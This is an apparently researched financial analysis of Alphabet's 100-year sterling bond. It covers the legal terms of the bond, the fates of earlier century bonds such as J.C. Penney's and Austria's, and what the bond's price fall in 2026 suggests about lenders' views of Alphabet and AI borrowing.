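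## What legal protection do the bondholders have over a century?

The same contract covers the notes due in 2126 and Alphabet's three-year notes. All five sterling tranches come under an indenture, a master contract between a borrower and a trustee who acts for the lenders, that Alphabet signed with a Bank of New York Mellon company in February 2016. The indenture protects the promised payments well, but it hardly limits how Alphabet may finance, run or break up its business before those payments fall due.

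This freedom matters more over 100 years than over three. A short-term lender who dislikes what a company is doing can wait for repayment and refuse to lend again, but a holder of the 2126 notes can only sell them, probably at a price that already reflects the bad news.

### Who owes the money?

Only the parent company, Alphabet Inc., owes the bondholders money, though its subsidiaries run most of the business. Alphabet warned in the prospectus supplement for the sale that the subsidiaries, including Google, do not guarantee the notes and have no duty to send the parent cash to pay them.

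Lawyers call the result structural subordination. Suppose a subsidiary has assets worth $150 million and owes its landlords and suppliers $80 million. Its parent owes bondholders $100 million and owns nothing except the subsidiary. If both companies fail, the landlords and suppliers take their $80 million first. The remaining $70 million passes to the parent as the subsidiary's owner, so the bondholders recover 70%. If they had lent directly to the subsidiary, all the creditors would have shared the $150 million and recovered 83%.

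The word "senior" in the description of the notes therefore refers only to their rank among the parent's own debts.

At the end of 2025, little debt ranked ahead of the notes. The parent had no secured debt. Google and the other subsidiaries had about $2.5 billion of finance leases, which accountants treat much like loans, but no long-term debt. The group had also signed leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun and so were not on the balance sheet. Future payments on these came to $58.5 billion, more than the $48.5 billion the group owed bondholders.

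Alphabet reported that its leases not yet begun had risen to $85.2 billion by the end of June, with terms of up to 26 years. By the end of September they had reached $130.5 billion, according to the company's next quarterly filing, as cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

The subsidiaries probably now have some ordinary debt too. The June accounts include $1.7 billion of "other long-term debt" that was not in the December accounts. Alphabet does not name the borrower, but in March it bought Intersect, which came with $1.2 billion of debt.

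According to Rijo, Alphabet also has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees, under which it would pay if other companies failed to pay for data centres or power equipment. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's 2025 accounts, puts the maximum for guarantees at $5.7 billion at the end of that year, but that figure covers only power equipment, so the difference between the two does not show how much the guarantees have grown.

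These totals overstate what could come ahead of the bondholders. Alphabet will receive chips, electricity and buildings for most of the money, and US bankruptcy law limits how much future rent a landlord can claim from a bankrupt tenant. The totals also cover the whole group. A party to a contract with Google has a claim on Google's assets ahead of the bondholders, but a party to a contract with Alphabet Inc. ranks equally with them.

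### What Alphabet remains free to do

The contract sets no minimum for Alphabet's earnings, cash or net worth. Banks often include such minimums in their loans so that they can intervene when a borrower weakens. If Alphabet declined for 20 years but still paid each coupon and kept the contract's few other promises, holders of the 2126 notes could do nothing except sell.

Alphabet can also borrow as much as it likes, and can pledge its assets to new lenders. If a company fails with $60 million of assets and $100 million of unsecured debt, its lenders recover 60%. If it had earlier borrowed another $40 million against those assets and lost the money, the secured lender would take $40 million and the unsecured lenders would recover only 20%. Companies in trouble often borrow this way, because few investors will lend to them without security. Alphabet could also sell its data centres and rent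 them back, and would then owe rent on property it used to own.

The contract does not restrict dividends, share buybacks or investments. If its business shrank, Alphabet could pay its remaining cash to shareholders, or spend it on a new business that fails, decades before the principal falls due. In a mild example of this freedom, Alphabet raised its 2026 spending plan twice after the sale without needing noteholders' consent.

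If another company takes control of Alphabet, the bondholders cannot demand repayment, even if the buyer loads the company with debt. A hostile takeover is almost impossible for now because Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, had about 60% of the votes in April 2025. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are among the holders of these shares. But a founder's Class B shares turn into ordinary one-vote shares when he dies, or nine months later if he has left control of them to the other founder, so this barrier will probably disappear long before 2126.

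A merger clause gives bondholders some protection. If Alphabet merges into another company, or transfers substantially all its assets to one, that company must be a US corporation and must take over the notes. The clause does not cover sales for cash, so Alphabet could sell Google, remain liable for the notes and pay much of the money to shareholders. If those payments left Alphabet unable to pay its debts, creditors could sue in a US court to reverse them, but they would have to win the case.

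A forced break-up would not trigger repayment either. In July Alphabet was still waiting for judgment in an advertising case in which the US Department of Justice had asked for structural remedies, such as the sale of part of the business.

### What the holders can enforce

The right to payment is much stronger. Alphabet needs the consent of every affected holder to delay a payment, reduce the interest or principal, or change the currency, while a majority can agree to change many other parts of the contract. Even if 51% of holders agreed in 2090 to move the repayment date to 2226, Alphabet could not force the rest to accept. Each holder can also sue for an overdue payment.

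If Alphabet is 30 days late with interest, the trustee or the holders of at least 25% of the notes can demand the whole principal at once. In a bankruptcy, the principal of all Alphabet's notes under the indenture becomes due automatically. This is valuable to the owner of a century bond because the £100 due in 2126, which was worth about 26 pence when investors bought the notes, becomes an immediate claim for £100, equal to the claim on a note due the following month. However, lenders whose notes matured before the bankruptcy will already have received their money in full.

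The indenture's standard list of defaults does not include missing a payment on other debt. If Alphabet failed to pay a different bond, holders of the 2126 notes might have to wait until it missed one of their own coupons or went bankrupt.

Alphabet can sell more of the same notes without bondholders' consent, which would weaken a large holder's position. An investor with £250 million of the notes now holds the 25% needed to demand repayment after a default. If Alphabet sold another £1 billion, that share would fall to 12.5%. The extra notes would make the bond easier to trade but might lower its price.

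### When can Alphabet repay early?

Alphabet can redeem the notes at any time, but before August 2125 it has to pay a make-whole price, designed to compensate holders for the interest they lose. With *g* as the yearly yield on a comparable gilt, the price for each £100 is the larger of £100 and

the sum of each remaining payment / (1 + *g* + 0.002)^*t*

where *t* is the number of years until the payment and 0.002 is the 20 basis points that the contract adds to the gilt yield. Holders also receive any interest that has built up since the last coupon.

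In February 2026 the 2073 gilt yielded 4.91%, compounded yearly. Discounting at 5.11%, 0.2 percentage points above that yield, gives a redemption price of about £119.75 for notes that investors had just bought for £99.73. The table repeats the calculation for other gilt yields, assuming 100 years remain and investors want a yield about 1.2 percentage points higher from Alphabet than from the gilt.

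| Gilt yield | Redemption price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £187.49 | £145.08 |
| 4.91% (February 2026) | £119.75 | £99.73 |
| 6% | £100.00 | £85.08 |

Alphabet would overpay in every row, so a fall in interest rates alone gives it little reason to use this right. It might use it to remove the notes before a reorganisation. An insurer that lost its coupons this way could replace about 96% of them by spending £119.75 on gilts at the February yield, if gilts of the right length existed.

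The contract doesn't name a specific gilt, which leaves room for argument about the redemption price. A gilt dealer picked by Alphabet chooses one with a maturity comparable to the notes' remaining life, as banks would when pricing a new corporate bond. The banks used the 2073 gilt at the sale, so it is the natural candidate today. Using the 2057 gilt instead would have lowered the redemption price to about £110.10, a difference of £97 million on the £1 billion issue.

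Holders have much less protection if US tax law changes, and Congress will have many chances to change it over a century. If the United States starts to withhold tax from interest paid to foreign investors, Alphabet must, with some exceptions, pay them enough extra to receive the full coupon. With a 10% tax, it would have to pay £6.81 instead of £6.125 on each £100. But a change in the law that creates this duty also lets Alphabet redeem all the notes at £100, with as little as 10 days' notice. If gilts then yielded 3%, holders would have to give up notes worth about £145 for £100.

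From August 2125, Alphabet can repay the notes early at face value for any reason. This would save it at most about six months of interest, which was worth less than a penny per £100 of notes when they were sold.

Unlike some bonds, these notes do not require Alphabet to pay regularly into a sinking fund to retire the debt. Such a fund would have cost very little, since £2.6 million invested at 6.14% in 2026 would grow to £1 billion by 2126.

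### What if the pound disappears?

Alphabet will pay in dollars if exchange controls or other events outside its control make sterling unavailable, or if public institutions in the international banking system stop using sterling for settlement. Paying in dollars would not count as a default. Britain had exchange controls from 1939 to 1979.

The exchange rate would be the one the US Federal Reserve mandated or, if it mandated none, the latest rate published in the *Wall Street Journal*. If Britain replaced the pound with another currency, the last published rate could therefore fix the dollar amount of every later payment. At $1.36 to the pound, the yearly interest on £100,000 of notes would be $8,330 until 2126. A British insurer would probably owe its annuities in the new currency, so the notes' dollar payments would no longer match them. The law creating that currency might set a conversion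 rate for old contracts, as the euro's did, but a New York court might have to decide whether that rate applied to the notes.

New York law governs the contract. If holders sued over unpaid notes and won, a New York state court would give its judgment in sterling and convert it into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the judgment. A British holder would then lose money if the pound rose against the dollar before Alphabet paid. The law may also change over the bond's 100-year term. The Trust Indenture Act, the federal law that sets the trustee's duties, dates only from 1939, and the present US bankruptcy code from 1978.

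Inflation will gradually make the £100,000 minimum holding easier for small investors to meet, but it will not affect the separate restrictions on selling the notes to the public, which do not depend on the amount.

### What do holders rely on instead?

Terms this light are usual for American companies with very high credit ratings, and Alphabet did not weaken them for its century bond. Bonds from companies lower in the investment-grade range more often limit secured borrowing, or let holders sell the bond back at 101% of face value if a takeover pushes the rating below investment grade. Companies already rated below investment grade usually have to accept limits on new debt and dividends as well. A company as strong as Alphabet can refuse all of these terms and still find plenty of buyers, though it is unusual for investors to accept so little protection for 100 years.

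Stricter terms would have protected the bondholders only partly. Nobody in 2026 could write a debt limit that would still make sense for Alphabet in 2080, and a majority of holders can waive many restrictions. But a limit on secured debt or a right to repayment after a takeover could still be useful decades later, because neither requires a forecast of Alphabet's business.

For now, bondholders rely mainly on Alphabet's income. In the first half of 2026, its interest costs were about $2.4 billion, or only about 3% of its operating cash flow, including interest counted as part of the cost of new buildings and equipment. In June, Alphabet also raised $49.5 billion by selling new shares and preferred stock that will convert into shares by 2029. Those investors would absorb losses before the bondholders did. The bond contract did not require Alphabet to raise this money, and does not stop it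 from paying the same amount back to shareholders later.

Alphabet's need for new loans may restrain it more than the contract does. It sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, as Rijo reported, and opened a seven-part euro sale on 2 November, according to EconoTimes. If it treated its existing lenders badly, new ones would demand higher yields. That restraint will last only while Alphabet wants to borrow and investors are willing to lend to it.

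## What became of earlier century bonds?

Investors have lost money on earlier century bonds through defaults and rising yields. The American department store chain J.C. Penney went bankrupt 23 years after selling its bond, and Argentina defaulted after three. Austria and Oxford University have made every payment due, but the prices of their bonds have fallen by around half as yields have risen.

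Most century bonds date from two waves. Large American companies sold them in the 1990s, and governments, universities and charities in the 2010s and the first years of the 2020s. These are the best known:

| Issuer | Year | Currency | Size at first sale | Coupon | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | 1993 | US dollar | $300 million | 7.55% | Repayable early since 2023 |
| Coca-Cola | 1993 | US dollar | $150 million | 7.375% | About $96 million left, worth well over face value |
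| IBM | 1996 | US dollar | $850 million | 7.125% | About $316 million left |
| J.C. Penney | 1997 | US dollar | $500 million | 7.625% | Bankrupt in 2020 |
| Motorola | 1997 | US dollar | $300 million | 5.22% | Half or less left, still paying |
| Rockwell | 1998 | US dollar | $200 million | 5.20% | Still paying |
| Mexico | 2010 | US dollar | $1 billion | 5.75% | Still paying |
| EDF | 2014 | Sterling | £1.35 billion | 6% | Still paying |
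| Mexico | 2014 | Sterling | £1 billion | 5.625% | Still paying |
| Argentina | 2017 | US dollar | $2.75 billion | 7.125% | Defaulted in 2020 |
| Austria | 2017 | Euro | €3.5 billion | 2.1% | Still paying, price 58.60 in February 2026 |
| Oxford University | 2017 | Sterling | £750 million | 2.544% | Still paying, price down by about half |
| Wellcome Trust | 2018 | Sterling | £750 million | 2.517% | Still paying, price probably down by about half |
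| Austria | 2020 | Euro | €2 billion | 0.85% | Still paying, price below 30 in February 2026 |

Press lists of these bonds differ. City AM puts IBM's bond at $500 million, but IBM's annual reports in the early 2000s listed $850 million. Some borrowers also issued more of the same bond later. Oxford sold another £250 million in 2020, and Austria's 2120 bond has grown to €5.8 billion.

### American companies in the 1990s

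Disney began the first wave of century bonds in July 1993, and Coca-Cola followed a day later. According to The Seattle Times' *Coca-Cola Follows Disney In Selling 100-Year Bonds* (1993), other companies had also been borrowing for unusually long periods, though no more than 50 years, to lock in what then seemed low interest rates.

Disney paid 7.55% and kept the right to repay after 30 years, while Coca-Cola paid 7.455% without that right, which has benefited its lenders. TradingView's *Coca-Cola Company 7.375% 29-JUL-2093* shows a yield of 5.43%, which corresponds to a price of about $135 per $100 of face value. Disney's lenders could not count on a similar gain, because from 2023 Disney could repay them whenever it could borrow more cheaply.

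In 2012, IBM tried to retire its expensive century debt by offering to swap any or all of its 7.125% bonds due in 2096 for cash and new 30-year notes paying 4% (IBM, 2012). TradingView's *International Business Machines Corporation 7.125% 01-DEC-2096* lists $316 million still outstanding, so IBM has retired most of the debt 70 years before it was due.

Motorola was one of the world's largest mobile phone makers when it issued a $300 million century bond in 1997. It split in two in 2011. Google bought the phone business the following year and soon sold it to Lenovo. The bond stayed with the other half, Motorola Solutions, which makes radios for police and other emergency services. Bondholders have received their interest throughout.

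Companies that sold century bonds in the 1990s paid around 7%, although the coupons of Motorola and Rockwell were lower. Those coupons misled The Daily Economy, which describes the companies as locking in rates "in the five-percent region". According to Rockwell's filing, it sold 30-year bonds with a coupon of 6.70% on the same day as its 5.20% century bond. Nobody would have accepted a much lower yield for lending 70 years longer, so investors must have bought the century bond far below face value. At a yield of 7%, they would have paid about $74 for each $100 of face value, and Rockwell would have received about $149 million rather than $200 million.

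The engine maker Cummins sold a similar bond in 1998, due in 2098 with a 5.65% coupon. Its prospectus bases the early repayment price partly on an "accreted" amount, the value of a discounted bond as it rises towards face value.

The discount also makes it harder to tell how much of Motorola's bond is left. Marcus Ashworth writes in a column on Advisor Perspectives that half of the $300 million remains. Motorola Solutions' *Debt and Credit Facilities*, a note to its 2025 accounts, values the remainder at $93 million. If the original buyers paid about $75 per $100 of face value, the remainder has a face value of roughly $125 million.

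### The Treasury's objection

US companies can deduct interest but not dividends, so tax law has to distinguish debt from shares. The Clinton administration thought a loan not due for 100 years was too much like a share. In December 1995 it proposed ending the deduction for interest on corporate debt lasting more than 40 years, and it tried again in its February 1997 budget. Congress did not pass it either time.

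The Treasury had a point about the economics. At Disney's yield of 7.55%, the $100 due in 2093 was worth less than 10 cents when investors bought the bond, so the bond was worth almost the same as a promise to pay interest forever. Preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and may never be repaid, are worth much the same. But a company can usually suspend a preferred dividend without going bankrupt, which it can't do with bond interest, and lenders' claims rank ahead of all shareholders'. These differences matter a great deal in a bad year, even if repayment is far off.

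Disney owed $22.65 million of interest a year on its century bond, and deducting it at the 35% federal tax rate of the time saved the company almost $8 million a year in tax. Some companies included a clause that let them shorten the bond's life if a change in the law ended the interest deduction.

The threat may also have encouraged companies to borrow sooner, since any company considering a century bond in early 1997 had a reason to sell it before Congress acted, whatever it thought of the credit market. City AM cites S&P data showing a record of about 40 issues in 1997, some of which might otherwise have come later or not at all.

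### How J.C. Penney's lenders lost their money

J.C. Penney was 95 years old when it sold its century bond in 1997. Standard & Poor's rated it A, in the middle of the investment-grade range, and the company had just had record holiday sales, according to *JCPenney's 100-Year Bond Gamble Falls Apart*, a 2013 Reuters article published by Business Insider. It was the only retailer to sell a century bond that year.

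By 2013, J.C. Penney's failed attempt to attract richer shoppers had reduced sales. The rating on its century bond had fallen to CCC−, and the bond traded at 67 cents on the dollar. The cost of insuring the company's debt implied a default probability of nearly 65% within five years and 85% within ten. The company defaulted between five and ten years later.

Some investors thought J.C. Penney's property would protect them. Bonnie Baha, a portfolio manager at the bond fund firm DoubleLine, doubted that large old shops were worth much in the age of Amazon. The property proved valuable, but holders of the century bond had no claim on it because they had lent without security. From 2013, J.C. Penney borrowed billions of dollars from other lenders by pledging its assets.

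JCPenney's last annual report before its bankruptcy (JCPenney, 2020) listed $2.44 billion of secured bonds and loans and $1.32 billion of unsecured notes, including all $500 million of its century debt. The century bond had fallen to 22.5 cents on the dollar by the time Wolf Street published *I'm in Awe of How Long Zombies Like J.C. Penney Keep Getting New Money to Burn*.

JCPenney filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, after the pandemic closed its shops. Fortune (2020) reported that its sales had already fallen from $19.9 billion in 2007 to $10.7 billion in 2019. In November JCPenney (2020) announced that the court had approved its plan. The lenders with the first claim on its assets, and those who had financed it during the bankruptcy, received 160 properties and all the distribution centres it owned. The shopping-centre owners Simon and Brookfield took over the retail business.

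J.C. Penney's *Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* ranked the century bond's holders with the other unsecured noteholders, including those whose notes were due in 2020, so the bond's longer term did not weaken their claim. They lost money because J.C. Penney still owed them in 2020. It had repaid the last of its 2019 notes on time, a few months before it ran out of money.

Investors' returns depended heavily on when they bought the bond. Someone who paid $100 in 1997 received about $175 in interest over 23 years. Even with no recovery from the bankruptcy, this investor would have earned about 5.3% a year. That is a positive return on a bond that failed with 77 years to go, but a poor one, since 30-year US government bonds yielded almost 7% in early 1997. An investor who paid $67 in 2013 received about $50 in interest before the bankruptcy and needed to recover $17 to break even.

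Other companies from the same wave had serious trouble but did not default. Ford, which City AM lists among the 1990s sellers, lost its investment-grade rating in 2005 and again in 2020 but kept paying.

### Governments, universities and charities

Mexico began the second wave in October 2010 with $1 billion due in 2110. It later sold century bonds in sterling and euros. EDF, the French electricity company, borrowed for 100 years in both dollars and sterling in January 2014. According to GlobalCapital, the trend in euros began with small private sales by Ireland, Belgium and the French railway company SNCF, before Austria held its public sale in 2017. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has sold four century bonds, the latest in 2022.

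Long-term interest rates were then lower than in the 1990s, and by the end of the decade they were the lowest on record. Austria paid 2.1% on its 100-year bond in 2017 and 0.85% on another in 2020. Investors bought these bonds because shorter bonds from the same governments paid even less, and some had negative yields.

Argentina was the exception. In June 2017, having emerged from its previous default only in 2016, it sold a 7.125% century bond at about $90 per $100 of face value. The yield was high, at around 7.9%, because of the country's record of default. In May 2020 Argentina missed interest payments on other bonds, and that summer it agreed with its creditors to replace most of its foreign debt. Holders of the century bond had to exchange it for new bonds that mature by 2046.

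Investors commonly valued the new bonds at about 55 cents for each dollar of the old debt. An original buyer had also received five half-yearly coupons totalling $17.81. At that valuation, the buyer got back about $73 for the $90 invested, a loss of 19%. The new bonds soon traded closer to 40 cents, which makes the loss about 36%.

Argentina defaulted on its 100-year bond three years after selling it in 2017, but the length of the term had little to do with the default. Argentina also stopped paying its shorter foreign bonds, including ten-year bonds bought in 2017. Holders of the 100-year bond had no chance of being repaid before the default, but most shorter bonds sold at the same time would not have matured by then either.

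### Losses without a default

Austria has the same S&P credit rating as Alphabet and has paid every coupon on its century bonds. But its 2.1% bond traded at €58.60 in February 2026, GlobalCapital reported, after its yield had risen from 2.112% to 3.68%. The first buyers had paid just under €100 and received eight coupons totalling €16.80, so they were down about 24% even after counting the coupons.

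Buyers of the 2020 bond did much worse. They paid about €98 and received €4.25 in interest over the next five and a half years, by which time the bond was worth less than €30. They lost around two thirds of their money, much more than buyers of Argentina's bond lost in a default, even though they had lent to one of the safest governments in Europe.

The bonds' prices fell mainly because interest rates began rising in late 2021, and their low coupons made the fall worse. Holders who never sell will still get every payment Austria promised. But they will receive only 0.85% a year until 2120, even though they could now lend to the same government at several times that rate. The low market price reflects this disadvantage.

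The same thing happened to Oxford. City AM reported in February 2026 that the university's bond was trading at less than a third of its price five years earlier. The earlier price was near the top of the market. At a yield of 5.5%, somewhat below Alphabet's, the bond would be worth about £47, which would put its 2021 price above £140. On that estimate, the buyers of 2017, who paid about £100, had lost roughly half.

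Oxford's bond could lose value without anyone doubting the university, which has taught students since the 11th century. Oxford owes about £19 million a year in interest on the original £750 million. At Alphabet's coupon, it would owe £46 million a year. The university has largely gained what its lenders lost, because it can use the money until 2117 at a rate that nobody would offer it today.

EDF has a weaker credit rating than Oxford, but it sold its sterling century bond when yields were higher, with a 6% coupon. Even if investors now wanted a 7% yield from EDF, the bond would be worth about £86 per £100 of face value. A buyer of sterling century bonds in the 2010s would have done better with EDF than with Oxford, despite the greater credit risk.

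Price falls of this kind can also reverse. In mid-2013, when investors expected the US Federal Reserve to slow its bond purchases, IBM's century bond fell 18% in price in about five months. Business Insider reported a 19.3% drop for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's bond due in 2111, which had the top rating of AAA. Neither borrower had become noticeably less likely to pay. US yields later fell to record lows, and holders who had kept their bonds recovered the loss, which rarely happens after a default.

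### Was Alphabet the first technology company since Motorola?

Bloomberg Law reported that Alphabet was the first since Motorola to sell a century bond. City AM questioned this because Rockwell Automation sold a bond due in 2098 the year after Motorola sold its own.

The date supports City AM. Rockwell sold its bond on 26 January 1998, a few months after Motorola's sale in autumn 1997. It is less clear whether Rockwell was a technology company. City AM calls it a "software and digital transformation business", which describes the present company. In 1998 it was Rockwell International, which reported results for businesses in factory automation, aircraft electronics and communications (Rockwell International, 1998). It also made modem chips, a business it spun off as Conexant around the end of that year.

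The index page for Rockwell International's *Form 424B3* (1998) shows that the US Securities and Exchange Commission listed the company under electronic components and accessories. Rockwell made modem chips and aircraft electronics, so it seems at least as much a technology company as a maker of phones and radios is. Financial databases usually class today's Rockwell Automation as an industrial company, which is probably why searches for technology borrowers miss it.

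"First since the 1990s" is therefore a safer description than "first since Motorola", though the choice changes the 28-year gap by only a few months. IBM borrowed for 100 years in 1996, so Alphabet is not the first technology company to do so.

### How many had borrowed for a century in sterling?

Another claim about the sale was that only three non-government borrowers had sold century bonds in sterling before: EDF, Oxford University and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The best-known sale by a government was Mexico's in 2014.

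Ashworth names only Oxford and the Wellcome Trust as earlier issuers of 100-year sterling bonds. He omits Mexico and EDF. Even if he meant to list only companies and charities, EDF should be included. Its £1.35 billion bond was also larger than Alphabet's century tranche, so Alphabet's was not the largest sterling century bond.

EDF does not fit neatly in the group because the French state owned more than 80% of it in 2014 and has owned all of it since 2023. Its lenders could reasonably expect some government help if it got into trouble. Oxford and the Wellcome Trust have no shareholders who could take money out of their endowments. Alphabet was the first listed company without a state as its main owner to sell a sterling century bond.

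The three earlier borrowers are therefore a poor guide to how Alphabet will fare. Their bonds provide plenty of evidence about how rising yields affect sterling century debt, but hardly any about how a technology company's ability to pay changes over decades. The American companies that issued century bonds in the 1990s are a closer comparison for that, and J.C. Penney's case is as relevant as IBM's.

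### Do century bonds mark market peaks?

Mackintosh argued after Alphabet's sale that century bonds tend to appear when credit is cheap, near the top of the market. GlobalCapital made a similar case. When investors have plenty of money and few ways to earn a good return, they accept longer terms and less compensation than usual. Borrowers respond by selling the longest bonds they can, often when optimism is near its peak.

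The reasoning is plausible, and some cases fit it well. Long-term US yields hit a low in October 1993, three months after Disney and Coca-Cola borrowed, and then rose by more than two percentage points in about a year. The record year of 1997 came just before Russia's default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, which made lenders everywhere demand higher spreads. The worst fall in bond prices for decades began within about 18 months of Austria selling its 0.85% bond.

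GlobalCapital adds the example of Rabobank, a Dutch bank that sold a dollar century bond in 2010 and lost its AAA rating from S&P in November 2011. This example is weaker because credit was hardly at its easiest in 2010. Lenders had become cautious after the 2008 crisis, and spreads on company bonds were narrower several times in the following decade.

Other sales came much too early to be useful warnings. American shares rose by another 57% between the end of 1997 and their peak in March 2000. A banker quoted by GlobalCapital said in 2017 that buyers of Austria's first century bond were choosing "short term performance over long term prudence", but the bond's price had more than doubled by 2019. An investor who had taken Austria's sale as a signal to leave the bond market would have missed that gain.

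Even the date of an individual bond can be weaker evidence of market excess than it looks. Mackintosh mentions a Coca-Cola bond from May 1998, three months before Russia's default. It was probably the 7% bond due on 15 May 2098 listed in TradingView's *Coca-Cola Enterprises, Inc. /Old/ 7.0% 15-MAY-2098 redemption*. Coca-Cola Enterprises was a bottling company with its own shareholders and much more debt than the Coca-Cola Company, which had sold its century bond in 1993.

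The number of century bonds also weakens the argument. According to the S&P data in City AM, borrowers have sold about 360 bonds of 100 years or more in the past 40 years, an average of nine a year, or about eight without the 40 or so sold in 1997. At that rate, somebody has probably sold one shortly before almost every market peak, and also before many long rises. People remember Austria's 2020 bond and J.C. Penney's 1997 bond because they went badly, but few remember Canadian Pacific's $900 million bond of 2015 as a market signal.

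Counting only the years when many borrowers sold century bonds avoids this problem but leaves very few cases. If there have been three such clusters, and a serious market fall has an even chance of starting in any three-year period, the chance that a fall followed each cluster would be one in eight (½ × ½ × ½), even if century bonds had no predictive value.

A match by chance is much more likely if a writer can choose which market peaked. A fall in government bonds, wider corporate spreads or a fall in shares could each count as a success. If each had an even chance of happening within three years, independently of the others, at least one would happen seven times out of eight. The chance of finding one after all three clusters would be (7/8)³, or 67%. These markets are not independent, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but an impressive record could easily be luck.

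The argument is unclear about which price was at its peak. Government yields and company spreads can peak at different times, and both differed between the two waves. In the 1990s, government yields were around 6% to 7%, and companies such as Coca-Cola locked in rates that soon looked expensive. Their lenders gained as yields fell for two decades. Around 2020, government yields were close to zero, so the borrowers gained and the lenders lost. Most lenders in the first wave did well, so the two waves were not the same mistake by investors.

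Alphabet's bond has a starting yield similar to those of the 1990s century bonds. GlobalCapital points out that interest rates were coming down from a recent peak when Alphabet borrowed, whereas many earlier century bonds were issued when rates were already low. If its yield rose by as much as the yield on Austria's 2.1% bond did, Alphabet's bond would lose about 20% of its price, half of what the Austrian bond lost.

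The comparison with 1997 is more worrying for spreads, which were close to record lows when Alphabet borrowed. If the market-peak argument applies to Alphabet's bond, it applies to the part of its price set by the spread. Spreads that low have more room to rise than to fall, but they can stay low for years, as they did in the mid-2000s, and the sale of a century bond doesn't help predict when they will rise.

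## What do the sale and later prices show about lenders' view of Alphabet and AI?

Between February and July 2026, the price of the 2126 notes fell from £99.73 to £89.98. Higher gilt yields, which lower the price of any long sterling bond, probably caused about two thirds of the fall. The rest came from a wider spread over gilts. Since February Alphabet has also borrowed in seven other currencies. It found plenty of lenders each time, but in dollars and euros, where earlier sales allow a comparison, it had to pay more than before.

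### Three explanations for the demand

At least three things could explain why investors ordered £9.5 billion of the 2126 notes, and each would lead to a different pattern of prices afterwards.

One possible explanation for the demand is trust in Alphabet. GlobalCapital took the sale as a sign that bond investors overwhelmingly supported the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at least for the time being. Chamath De Silva, head of fixed income at the Australian fund manager Betashares, made a similar case when Alphabet sold Australian dollar notes in August. According to Webull, he thought investors saw a chance to lend to one of the world's strongest companies at an attractive price. If trust explains the demand, Alphabet's spread should depend on its own finances, and bad news about AI should widen it only by making Alphabet less able to pay its debts.

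Cheap credit and enthusiasm for AI are another possible explanation. On the day of the sale, when spreads were close to record lows, Bloomberg wrote of the "huge appetite from credit markets" to fund technology companies. TechRepublic reported that Alex Ralph, a portfolio manager at Nedgroup Investments, questioned lending for so long in such a changeable industry and thought that century bonds tended to appear at market tops. If this explanation is right, spreads should widen for all AI borrowers together when sentiment worsens, even for those whose finances have not weakened.

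The demand may also have had little to do with investors' views of Alphabet. Index funds needed its sterling notes regardless, as Jack Daley of TwentyFour Asset Management pointed out in Gulf Times, and insurers wanted long sterling bonds that yield more than gilts. If so, the 2126 notes should keep their value better than Alphabet's bonds in other currencies, and their price should depend more on the supply of long bonds than on news about AI.

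Other hyperscalers should then find similar demand for their sterling bonds. Nuwan Goonetilleke of Phoenix Group told City AM that he expected similar sales to follow. Amazon sold sterling bonds in September, but its longest notes last only 19 years, so the sale did not test demand for 100-year debt.

The February order book is consistent with all three explanations, and some people held more than one of them. Richard Carter, head of fixed income research at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, told City AM that the sale fitted the story of very high AI borrowing, but that he saw very little sign of "indigestion" in the market for safer corporate bonds.

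### How much of the fall was about Alphabet?

The notes began trading close to their sale price. In *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure*, Lyon (2026) reported on 23 July that they had lost more than 7% of their value in five months. That day the price fell below £90 for the first time, to £89.978, according to the Chinese news report *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* by 钛媒体. An investor who bought at the sale had lost 9.8% of the purchase price, or about 7% after counting the £2.68 of interest that had built up since February.

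At £89.978 the notes yield about 6.70%, compounded half-yearly, up from 6.05% at the sale. 钛媒体 also reported that their spread over a risk-free benchmark had at one point reached 139.8 basis points, compared with 120 at the sale. If both spreads use the same gilt, the wider spread accounts for about 20 of the 65 basis points of extra yield and about £3 of the £9.75 fall in price. Higher gilt yields account for the other 45 basis points and about £6.75.

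But 钛媒体 does not name the benchmark, and the result depends heavily on which gilt is used. Alphabet's banks used the gilt due in 2073, but the spread over the gilt due in 2057 was only 76 basis points at the time of the sale. The table repeats the calculation for both gilts.

| Benchmark for the July spread | Spread at sale | Reported high | Wider by | Implied rise in gilt yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
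| Gilt due 2073 | 120 | 139.8 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Gilt due 2057 | 76 | 139.8 | about 64 | about 1 |

The July figure is much more likely to be a spread over the 2073 gilt than over the 2057 gilt. If it were over the 2057 gilt, almost the whole fall would reflect a worse opinion of Alphabet, and long gilt yields would have to have barely changed, but they had climbed a lot. Lyon describes yields rising across developed economies after the United States first struck Iran in late February, with British government debt under particular stress. The July figure might also be a spread over swap rates, the fixed rates that banks exchange for floating ones, and there is no published February figure to compare with that.

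The spread of 139.8 basis points was a high, so the spread may have been narrower on 23 July. If it was 130 that day, for example, gilts caused about 55 of the 65 basis points. The spread contributed at most 20 basis points, as long as the benchmark is the 2073 gilt.

Lenders who bought the 2073 gilt instead of Alphabet's notes would have done no better. If the gilt's yield rose by 45 basis points, its price fell by about 10%, because its duration is much longer than that of the 2126 notes. The gilt's buyers would also have earned less interest.

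The part of the fall that came from gilts had several causes. Lyon emphasises the war, which made investors expect higher inflation, especially in Britain because it imports much of its energy. 钛媒体 adds worries about government deficits. Neither cause has much to do with lenders' view of AI, although the AI investment boom may have raised interest rates everywhere a little by increasing demand for borrowed money.

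Even the 20-basis-point rise in the spread may not be specific to Alphabet. According to PwC, wider credit spreads added more than 20 basis points to the yield on long AA-rated sterling bonds in the first quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough, because that quarter began before the sale and ended well before July. But if most of the widening came after 10 February, when spreads were near their lows, Alphabet's notes had done about as well by July as other highly rated borrowers' bonds.

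钛媒体 warned that each further rise of one percentage point in the yield could cut the price of each pound of notes by nearly 15 pence. It seems to have mistaken a fall of nearly 15% for one of nearly 15 pence. In July the notes' modified duration was a little under 15, which implies a loss of about 13.5 pence at a price of 90 pence. Convexity would have reduced that loss to about 11.5 pence, leaving the price at about 78.5 pence.

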